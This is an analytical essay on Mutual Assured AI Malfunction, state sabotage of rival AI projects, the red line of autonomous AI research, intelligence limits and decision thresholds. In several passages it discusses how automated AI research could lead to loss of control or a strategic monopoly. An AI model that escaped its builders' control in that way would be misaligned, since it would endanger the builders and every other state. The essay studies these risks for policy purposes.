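# Who Decides When a Rival AI Project Is Dangerous Enough to Sabotage

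## Deterrence by sabotage and the judgement it requires

Sabotage-based deterrence means discouraging a rival state's AI project by threatening to disrupt or disable it. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper is about what states will do to stop one another from being the first to get superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

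Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a state that sabotages a project to prevent superintelligence is acting on a forecast. Some person or office has to make that forecast and decide which of the many projects training large AI models is the dangerous one.

### Why either outcome could alarm a rival

The case for sabotage, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes it, starts from two possible outcomes when a state builds superintelligence. If the state loses control, the system could endanger every state, including the builder. If it keeps control, it could use the system to undermine its rivals' security. In the extreme case, it would hold what Hendrycks and Schmidt's circle call a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that every other state, including nuclear powers, is subject to its will.

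A rival government has reason to stop the project whether or not it thinks the engineers can control a superintelligent system, because it fears domination if they can and disaster if they can't. Much of the argument's appeal is that the government doesn't have to settle whether such control is possible, a question on which researchers disagree sharply.

The fork only opens, though, once somebody has succeeded. Sabotage comes earlier, when success is a matter of odds. Write p for the chance that a project, left alone, produces superintelligence, and q for the chance that its builders then lose control. Let L be the rival's loss if they lose control, D its loss if they keep control and dominate, and C the cost of sabotage, retaliation included. On the simplest reckoning, and supposing the sabotage works, the rival gains by acting when

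p × (q × L + (1 − q) × D) > C

The fork shows that if L and D are both enormous, the sum in the brackets is enormous whatever q is. But it doesn't give a value for p, which distinguishes a state on the verge of dominance from a company training a better coding assistant. It also doesn't fix the value of D, which depends partly on what the builder intends to do with its lead. When the losses are large enough, even a tiny p satisfies the inequality, so almost any advanced AI project qualifies for sabotage. A government that reasons this way needs a threshold for p, which the fork does not provide.

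The two branches also differ in whom the sabotage protects. Stopping a project that would have escaped control protects everyone, including the people of the target state, while stopping one that would have made a rival dominant protects the saboteur and may leave it in the lead. Supporters and commentators tend to mention the two dangers together. When Lawfare introduced an interview with Hendrycks, for example, it described "unilateral domination or catastrophic loss of control" as a single risk that great powers might refuse to accept.

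### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and this expectation is supposed to deter it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the rivals' options on an escalation ladder with five rungs: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, strikes on data centers, and wider hostilities.

They offer this partly as a description of the world, arguing that sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy and so MAIM "already describes" the AI superpowers' position. Restatements are more guarded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, wrote that capable nations "would likely threaten" sabotage, and the Center for AI Safety had used the same conditional. The conditional is easier to defend. States can certainly spy on and damage one another's computing facilities, but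 the exposure of its data centers doesn't tell a state contemplating a bid for dominance what it must know to be deterred. It has to know of the threat, believe it, and have a fair idea of what would trigger it.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff needs to be made more stable, and the rest of their proposal is about how to do that. They want governments to make the escalation ladder explicit, so that neither side mistakes a limited action for the start of a larger attack. They want states to develop ways to disable projects by cyberattack, so that leaders don't have to use missiles, and to build data centers away from cities. They also want states to use inspections to help distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary commercial AI. The CAIS Action Fund, a sister organization of Hendrycks's center, has pressed policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

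So MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. If states will sabotage each other's projects regardless of what anyone thinks, an outsider can only try to limit the damage. But anyone who recommends MAIM is recommending that governments have the power to judge research in other countries, and should explain who should exercise that power and within what limits.

### Acting before the event

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each of two nuclear powers could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. Fear of retaliation keeps either side from striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues see the two as compatible, with nuclear powers remaining under MAD and acquiring a second shared vulnerability.

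Nuclear retaliation and sabotage of an AI project differ in timing. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already been launched, so the government ordering it does not have to estimate whether the enemy might one day become a threat. Sabotage has to come before the feared event because, according to the theory, no response afterwards would be useful. A state with a strategic monopoly could withstand retaliation, and retaliating against a state that has lost control of its AI system would not restore control. Somebody must therefore judge in advance that a project is dangerous enough to sabotage.

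Nuclear deterrence also required judgement. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged within minutes that the report was false. He was judging a question of fact, and he would have learned the answer within half an hour. But it may take years to learn whether a particular training run leads to a strategic monopoly, and sabotaging the run makes it impossible to find out.

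A superintelligence project is also much harder to identify than a nuclear first strike, which resembles very little else that a state does. For most of its life, the project would look like commercial AI development, with the same chips and buildings and quite possibly the same companies. The covert rungs of the ladder fit poorly with deterrence, because a government that secretly spoils a rival's training run disables the project but deters nobody unless the victim finds out.

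*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is harsher. It calls MAIM "demonstrably false" and a poor analogy because MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. It adds that uncertainty about when rivals will act raises the risk of miscalculation. That worry seems right. Under MAD, a surprise attack gains nothing because the victim can still reply in kind. Under MAIM, the state that sabotages first may come out ahead, and a state that expects sabotage has reason to hurry and to hide, which makes its project look more alarming from outside. But "demonstrably false" goes too far. States can fall into a pattern of mutual sabotage that never settles down, in which case MAIM would be correct as a prediction but a poor strategy to recommend.

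Strategists distinguish between pre-emptive action, which meets an attack that is about to happen, and preventive action, which targets a threat that may arise later, while it is still weak enough to stop. Because pre-emption requires an imminent attack, it must be based on signs that other people can check, such as troops massing at a border, and a country's growing strength alone can't justify it. Preventive action doesn't require such signs.

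Writing on MAIM is inconsistent about whether sabotage would be preventive or pre-emptive. Hendrycks and colleagues, like the Center for AI Safety, call it preventive, while Hendrycks and Khoja describe states that "preemptively sabotage" projects they perceive as "imminent threats to their survival". Most sabotage under MAIM would be preventive, although pre-emption sounds more defensible. A project nearing superintelligence is about to gain a capability, but its owners may not have decided to attack anyone. The closest case to true pre-emption would be stopping a system that was about to escape control, where completing the project might itself be the harm, though even that harm depends on control actually failing.

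Hendrycks and colleagues draw their precedents from the early nuclear age. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb. In the 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program to stop it from building one. The United States held back both times. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and China in 1964, and the nuclear wars that advocates of prevention feared did not follow.

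Two cases are limited evidence, and a defender of MAIM can reply that superintelligence, unlike the bomb, would leave rivals no time to build their own. But the cases are instructive because nobody acted. If American aircraft had destroyed the Chinese facilities, no one would have learned that the world could live with a Chinese bomb, and the strike would have been considered a success. Similarly, after sabotage, a false positive (a harmless AI project judged to be dangerous) looks the same as a project that really was dangerous.

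### The American and Chinese frontiers in late 2026

For now, the United States and China are the states that matter most here. The United States leads by months, though estimates of how many depend on who is measuring and what they measure.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 had come from the United States. Through about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. In the spring of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that, on cyber tasks alone, the two leading open-weight models (models anyone can download), both Chinese, trailed by four to seven months. The newsletter Import AI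 (2026) reported that estimate in July and noted that the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Then the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and for a few days the gap seemed to have closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. A week after the release, the UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the leading models in the skills most relevant to sabotage. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. When asked to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the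 best models did so for about 20. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth place in one global ranking by mid-September. In the same story, the China scholar Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile".

The autumn figures disagree in the same way. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page ranked Moonshot's next model fourth on its intelligence index, yet EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on that index. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months as export controls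 take effect. Benchmark percentages and delays in months measure different things, so these numbers conflict less than the headlines do. A lag of four to nine months fits most of them, with Chinese models closer on some tasks.

Public rankings cover only models that companies have released or previewed. A government worried about superintelligence would care more about the models rival laboratories are running in private.

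The Chinese AI industry is also less concentrated than the American one. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese firms produce competitive models. One of them is the food-delivery company Meituan, which entered the race in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. A Chinese official looking for the destabilizing American project can therefore start with three obvious companies, while an American official looking for the Chinese one has to consider dozens, possibly including companies not known mainly for AI.

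Either official would be judging a close competitor, and the answer would affect their own country's standing. Which states, and which officials within them, have the discretion to make that judgement? Can a government's concern for safety be separated from its wish for dominance when a single act of sabotage would serve both? What could make the judgement legitimate, so that other states, even the one whose project might be sabotaged, would have reasons to accept it beyond being too weak to resist?

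## What the proposals count as a destabilizing project

Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "destabilizing" throughout their paper without defining it. The closest they come to a rule is saying that a government should expect its project to be disabled if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

### A test of belief

Taken as a definition, that remark makes a project destabilizing whenever a rival government thinks it is, whether or not the project could produce superintelligence. The definition would include a laboratory years away from anything dangerous if a foreign intelligence service had misread its electricity use, and would exclude a laboratory close to superintelligence that nobody abroad had noticed.

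The word "any" lowers the bar further, because it is enough for the most nervous government to consider a project dangerous. Suppose five states can sabotage a harmless project, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly believing it dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Real governments share intelligence and rumors, so their mistakes would overlap and the chance would be lower, but still above 10 percent.

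"Unacceptable" has no fixed meaning either. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They want AI developers to stay near that figure but expect officials in a race to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control, which is more than 30,000 times as high. A government that held to Compton's figure might find every frontier laboratory, including its own, unacceptable.

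The remark is reasonable as a prediction, since governments act on what they believe, but as a standard it leaves the target without a defense. Even if the owners of a sabotaged project proved that it was harmless, they would not have shown that the saboteur broke the rule, because the rule depends on what the saboteur believed. Hendrycks and Khoja also tie sabotage to what a rival perceives, so the wording was not accidental.

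### The more definite markers

Hendrycks and colleagues offer some more specific markers, the broadest of which is a bid for strategic monopoly. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries but would remain vulnerable to their nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure all at once would give subnuclear dominance. A missile shield good enough to stop a retaliatory strike, or sensors that revealed every submarine, could give a monopoly.

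That distinction could have kept the class of destabilizing projects small, but the paper doesn't apply it consistently. Elsewhere Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", a much lower threshold that a merely successful AI industry might cross. The word "bid" also suggests that the builder's intentions matter, so a hostile aim would count against a project. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, such as a promise from the United States to Russia, so a peaceful aim would do little to clear a project.

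Hendrycks and colleagues mainly identify a destabilizing project by an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. They give the example of a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which its owners copy 10,000 times and run around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They consider a loss of control "highly likely" if anyone starts such a process at full speed, and a strategic monopoly possible if control holds. Because a recursion is an activity, spies or inspectors could at least look for it, whereas they can't look for a bid for monopoly.

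In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues list three "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They offer the list in answer to a question about what "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means, as a better guide to policy than that vague term, and not as a set of triggers for sabotage. Their table of threats and responses assigns terrorism to nonproliferation, meaning controls on chips and models, and reserves sabotage for superweapons and for losing control of a recursion. Treating each capability as a trigger would be absurd, because the paper reports that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests in early 2025.

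The proposals also treat self-protection as a sign of a destabilizing project, though they don't list it as one. Hendrycks and colleagues advise companies to secure their models against well-financed terrorists but not against the best efforts of the most capable states, and they want governments to agree not to fortify data centers. If a rival hardens its project and refuses demands for transparency, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. That inference is weak, because anyone who fears sabotage has reason to harden even a commercial data center.

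In the paper's conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will eventually run a slow recursion together, under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. Autonomous research, the main marker, therefore doesn't make a project destabilizing by itself. A foreign government would also have to judge how fast the research goes, who supervises it and who benefits.

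### Seven conditions for deterrence

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published a month after the original paper, David Abecassis examined whether the threat of sabotage could deter anyone. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit, and the essay favors deterring states from developing advanced AI at all. Abecassis drew on the literature of military deterrence for a checklist built around the red line, a stated act or capability that would trigger a response. A threat deters only if:

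1. the rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the state making the threat can monitor the line;
3. it can communicate the line clearly;
4. the rival believes that it has the means to carry out the threat;
5. the rival believes that it has the will to do so;
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain;
7. the rival responds to costs and benefits at all.

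Abecassis has doubts about several of the last four, mostly because sabotage might only delay a project. But the essay treats the first three, which concern the line itself, as MAIM's main weakness.

Progress toward a recursion is gradual, with AI systems taking over a little more of the research each month. Abecassis compares this with "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances by steps too small for any one of them to justify a war. A state could likewise reach fully autonomous research without visibly crossing a line. Autonomous software development is an ordinary commercial product, and once a government saw it become autonomous AI research, it might have very little time before it faced a weapon built with the results. A red line is still possible, just as a speed limit sets one number on a continuous scale, but somebody has to choose the threshold and rivals have to accept it.

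General capabilities make the second condition hard to meet. A company that trains a model to be the best in the world at programming will usually also get a model that is better at AI research, even if that wasn't the goal. Abecassis infers that the line would have to cover frontier development in general, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want ordinary AI progress to continue undisturbed. A foreign government would also have to predict what a rival's next model will be able to do. Even the developers can't reliably predict how good it will be at, say, finding software flaws, and they can extend a finished model's abilities with further training or better tools.

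The most fundamental objection concerns how the watching state would get its information. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so that it needn't rely on spying alone to decide whether sabotage is justified. MIRI calls this circular, because the state can't make a believable threat unless it can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell. The essay's solution is for the state to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unconnected with AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. Abecassis likens this to blackmail and notes that states have reason to resist it.

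Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is that deterrence can start from what each state can do alone. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival laboratories and don't need permission. On this account, espionage supports the first rough threats, those threats produce some transparency, and the transparency lets states draw more precise lines. This breaks the logical circle, but states would make the earliest threats with the poorest information, before either side had learned to read the other.

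### What ambiguity can and can't do

Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge that MAIM has no red line. They write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is engineering the next generation with no human involvement. They answer the worry that a recursion could move too fast for any response by saying that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

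Much of the dispute depends on how long a recursion would take. If it takes a year, governments can wait until they see the fleet at work, and a vague boundary does little harm because nobody has to act near it. If it takes weeks, a government that waits for a clear case may be too late, and it will be tempted to act while the evidence is still ambiguous. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that recursion might be too late a line, and suggest that inspections could then support earlier ones. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. That would be easier to monitor because outsiders can see these activities, but it would also cover many projects that have nothing to do with recursion.

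Their more general defense is that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival has tested that threshold. This vagueness is a good answer to salami slicing, because a government that doesn't know exactly where the line is has to leave a margin instead of going right up to it.

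The power grid example is weaker than the idea it illustrates. Rivals may have spared the American grid for many reasons, including fear of ordinary retaliation. The generals are vague about how severe an attack would have to be to draw a response, but everyone can at least agree that a blackout has happened. With a recursion, it is also unclear whether one has happened at all.

AI researchers have noticed that it is hard to draw an exact line that still serves its purpose. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed were divided over red lines for autonomous research. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude line will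 sometimes stop the wrong project, but it leaves its enforcers little room to bend it. A flexible standard can fit the danger better, but the result depends more on the judgment of the person applying it.

Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with law has the same problem. They note that law often uses deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrains behavior, while tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, is fragile. But "reasonable" works in law because a judge or jury applies it after hearing both sides, and earlier decisions narrow its meaning over time. Self-defense is the closest parallel. In most American courts, a person who claims it must have reasonably, not just sincerely, believed that the danger was imminent, and a jury decides whether the belief was reasonable. MAIM also relies on a belief about danger, but it doesn't require that belief to be reasonable, and no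 jury reviews it. The state that feels threatened interprets the standard, decides whether a rival has breached it and carries out the penalty.

An ambiguous line can deter a rival by making it afraid to act, without justifying sabotage afterwards. To justify sabotage, a state has to give other states a reason they can check against something it said beforehand, and an ambiguous line gives them little to check. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if all other communication fails, early escalations "act as a message that a line has been crossed". That may be an effective way to teach a rival where the line is, but it also punishes the rival for breaking a rule it didn't know about.

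They also make a separate argument that sabotage is legitimate because the project itself is the aggression. In their view, pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so threatening to sabotage the project is self-defense and can be proportionate. The argument has force if a state really is pursuing such dominance, but it can't help identify whether a state is doing so, because it assumes that somebody has already identified this correctly.

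### The recursion line and three American laboratories

In the autumn of 2026, three American developers disclosed, or let outsiders estimate, how much of their research AI had taken over. These disclosures and estimates test whether anyone can use the recursion line.

OpenAI measured tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, the company estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

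| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

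Agents that fail at more than half of the shorter tasks aren't doing fully autonomous research, so they don't meet the MAIM paper's definition of a recursion. Even a score of 100 percent wouldn't show that they met it, because people might still be choosing the tasks and deciding what to do with the results.

A worried rival would notice that the figure for the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each month, it will reach 100 percent in early 2028. If it keeps doubling every seven months, it will do so by June 2027. If the remaining tasks are the hard ones, it may level off below 100 percent. The two data points fit all three forecasts, so a government that had already decided to act could cite whichever one justified its decision.

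In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because agents can do many more of the small tasks without speeding up the whole process if something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits the pace.

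Anthropic appears to be furthest along. The evaluation nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

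That range matters because Anthropic's own threshold is a factor of two. Under its safety policy, the company reaches the threshold of dramatic acceleration when progress runs, or is about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thinks the company has already crossed it. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the company's models as of mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

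So well-informed people disagree about whether a line has been crossed, even though the line is numerical, the company wrote it, and the outsiders had the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence service would have less information. METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it as information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial version of MIRI's circle, because the facts that would show whether a laboratory is close to a recursion would also help a competitor get there. That gives a state a defensible reason to refuse the inspections that MAIM depends on.

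Even the size of the acceleration depends on what one measures. Cotra works backwards from the doubling as follows. Capabilities grow through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must be improving by more than twice the old rate for the total to double, perhaps two to three times once one allows for uncertainty. Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as their own labor. If both inputs matter equally, and experimental computing power hasn't sped up, then

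speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labor)

and the labor speed-up is the square of two to three, or about four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current figure at around ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

An official could therefore describe the same laboratory as moving twice as fast or as employing researchers who work ten times as fast. The second number matches the tenfold speed-up in the MAIM paper, but the paper's figure refers to overall AI progress, for which Anthropic's figure is about two. Neither number measures autonomy, which defines a recursion. A laboratory could speed up enormously while people still direct every project, or hand everything over to AI systems and gain very little speed.

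### When the leading state is closest to the line

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American. None has crossed the recursion line in the MAIM proposal, but by their own accounts OpenAI and Anthropic are moving toward it. Chinese developers trail by months on general measures of capability. A Chinese company, or another American one, may have automated more of its research without disclosing it. But on the public evidence, a government that applied the line evenly would look first at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco.

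In proposing MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues accept in principle that an American project could be destabilizing. They argue against a government-run "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in the United States partly because China would respond to it. They also write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already underway. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and the executives they quote, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, both run American companies. A Chinese official could argue for sabotaging an American laboratory almost entirely from these passages.

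If Washington adopted recursion as its red line, it would have to stop its own companies from crossing it or justify exempting them. Stopping them would make the threat against others much easier to defend, but would give up some of the American lead. MIRI reads MAIM as including such limits on domestic AI development. To justify an exemption, Washington could claim that American projects are safer. The exception that Hendrycks and colleagues allow, for a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, wouldn't cover those projects, because METR was at Anthropic by the company's agreement and no foreign government took part.

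The remaining option is to define a destabilizing project in a way that excludes American companies' work. The words "fully autonomous" make this easy, since a company can keep a person to approve whatever the AI systems propose. In their discussion of military command, Hendrycks and colleagues worry that human oversight could shrink to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". The same could happen in a laboratory. American officials who knew the staff might count that person's approval as real oversight but not accept the same arrangement in a Chinese laboratory.

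Before acting on evidence about a Chinese laboratory, American officials could ask whether they would accept the same evidence as grounds for China to sabotage Anthropic. METR's findings are far better evidence than a spy is likely to obtain, and it is hard to imagine anyone in Washington accepting them as grounds for sabotage.

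## How evidence about a rival project becomes a decision to act

METR could interview Anthropic's employees and read its internal data, but an intelligence service watching a foreign laboratory usually has to infer what is happening inside from what it can see outside. Its government must then estimate how likely the project is to be dangerous and decide how high that likelihood must be before it acts. Two governments that agree on the estimate can still reach opposite decisions because they set different thresholds for acting.

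### What outsiders can see

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to watch one another's chips, computing power, data centers and scientists' activities. Each of these signals has both a worrying and an ordinary explanation.

| What outsiders can see | What it might mean | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large purchases of advanced chips | A huge training run is coming | A new cloud service |
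| A jump in electricity use | A training run has started | More customers for existing models |
| New buildings on satellite images | More computing power for AI research | Commercial growth |
| Researchers who stop publishing | Secret work on a new method | Trade secrecy |
| Stolen documents | The laboratory is close to a breakthrough | Old plans, sales talk or planted fakes |

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Similar silence from an AI company would be much weaker evidence today, because AI companies routinely keep their methods quiet to protect their business.

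An outsider can't tell from a laboratory's chips, buildings and electricity use how autonomous its research is, because a laboratory where people choose every experiment can have the same hardware as one where AI systems choose them. An outsider also can't see how well the builders control their system, and the builders themselves may not know. A spy who copied every safety document would learn only what the staff believed about their control of the system, and they could be wrong.

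The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, considers this MAIM's critical weakness. Arnold argues that hardware is a poor proxy for progress, because better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data can matter as much and are far harder to spot. The main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies spent on their frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. R1 is good evidence that a rival can catch up with less hardware than outsiders expect, but weaker evidence that anyone could reach superintelligence that way, since DeepSeek was following a path that other companies had already shown to work.

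Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts too rapid for spies and analysts to keep up with. For instance, OpenAI's task success rates jumped between March and October 2026, so a document stolen in March would have been badly out of date by October.

Monitoring a rival's AI work is harder still when it is spread across many laboratories and sites. Arnold thinks China can monitor American projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that faces few limits on counterintelligence at home. American analysts can download and test the many models that Chinese companies release openly, but those tests reveal little about models still in training. If Arnold is right, the United States would often have to judge Chinese projects on poorer evidence than China has about American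 ones.

Victims of spying can't easily tell monitoring from theft, because stolen research is useful to a competitor. A state that expects spies may also plant false information. Arnold, for example, imagines China understating its progress to avoid sabotage. A company that is raising money, by contrast, has reason to sound closer to a breakthrough than it is.

Analysts can therefore overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new architecture. Arnold doubts that either government could tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones both accurately and in time.

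### From a warning to a probability

Even a good intelligence service will raise many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 5 percent of the advanced AI projects in rival states are dangerous. Intelligence flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones, and also 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
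|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flagged projects, 45 are dangerous, so a flagged project has about a 32 percent chance of being dangerous, even though the service is right nine times out of ten about dangerous and harmless projects alike. An official who hears that the service is "90 percent accurate" may easily think a flagged project has a 90 percent chance of being dangerous. For that to be correct, with the same 5 percent of projects dangerous, the service would have to flag only about one in 190 harmless projects.

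The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all projects that are dangerous. If it is 1 percent, a flagged project has only an 8 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is 20 percent, the chance is 69 percent. Nobody can calculate the real base rate from past cases, because nobody has built superintelligence. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, a book on how governments assess uncertainty, considers this kind of problem the central difficulty in international politics, where "the most important judgments also tend to be the most subjective". Analysts can argue about satellite images, but an official may set the base rate from little more than a general view of China or of AI.

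A second source would help a great deal if it were independent, so a minister with two reports needs to know where both came from. If another agency, with the same error rates and its own evidence, also flags the project, the chance of danger rises from 32 to 81 percent. If the other agency clears the project, the chance falls back to 5 percent. But if the second agency is relying on the first one's report or the same informant, its agreement adds nothing and the chance is still 32 percent.

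### How likely is likely enough

Whether to act depends not only on how likely the project is to be dangerous, but also on what the government stands to gain by acting and what it would lose by being wrong. Let p now stand for the probability that the project is dangerous, H for the harm that successful sabotage would avert, and s for the chance that the sabotage works. Acting brings a loss K in any case. If the project was harmless, the government suffers an additional loss F, which might include the anger of allies and retaliation by a victim that did nothing to provoke the attack.

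On average, acting averts p × s × H of harm. The government pays K for certain and F with probability 1 − p. Compared with doing nothing, it gains by acting when

psH − K − (1 − p)F > 0

and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > (K + F) / (sH + F)

This inequality expands the earlier one for the two ways superintelligence could alarm a rival. The earlier version left out the chance that the sabotage would fail and included no extra penalty for a mistake.

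If H is 100, in arbitrary units, and s is 0.5, the threshold is 30/65, or 0.46, for a government with K = F = 15, and 6/53, or 0.11, for a government with K = F = 3. The flagged project from the example has a 32 percent chance of being dangerous, so the first government leaves it alone and the second sabotages it. Both have the same evidence, believe the same odds and fear the same harm. They decide differently only because the second government loses less by acting, as a strong state with little to fear from retaliation usually would.

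These figures include only the losses that matter to the government considering sabotage. It counts the victim's ruined research, or the people killed in a strike on a data center, only if it cares about them or expects to suffer for them later. If the second government did count the victim's losses, and this raised F from 3 to 25, its threshold would become 28/75, or 0.37, and it would leave the project alone. Whether sabotage looks justified can therefore depend on whose losses the official making the calculation includes.

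Doubts about how well sabotage will work also raise the threshold. If sabotage has only a one-in-five chance of working, the government with costs of 15 needs to be 86 percent sure that the project is dangerous. If sabotage only delays a project, as MIRI warns in its essay on MAIM, H should be the value of the delay, which may be much less than the value of preventing superintelligence.

As H rises without limit, the threshold approaches zero. Writers on superintelligence often treat national survival, or the survival of humanity, as a stake without limit. With K and F still at 15 and s at 0.5, raising H from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 46 percent to about 6 percent. Raising H to 20,000 lowers it to 0.3 percent.

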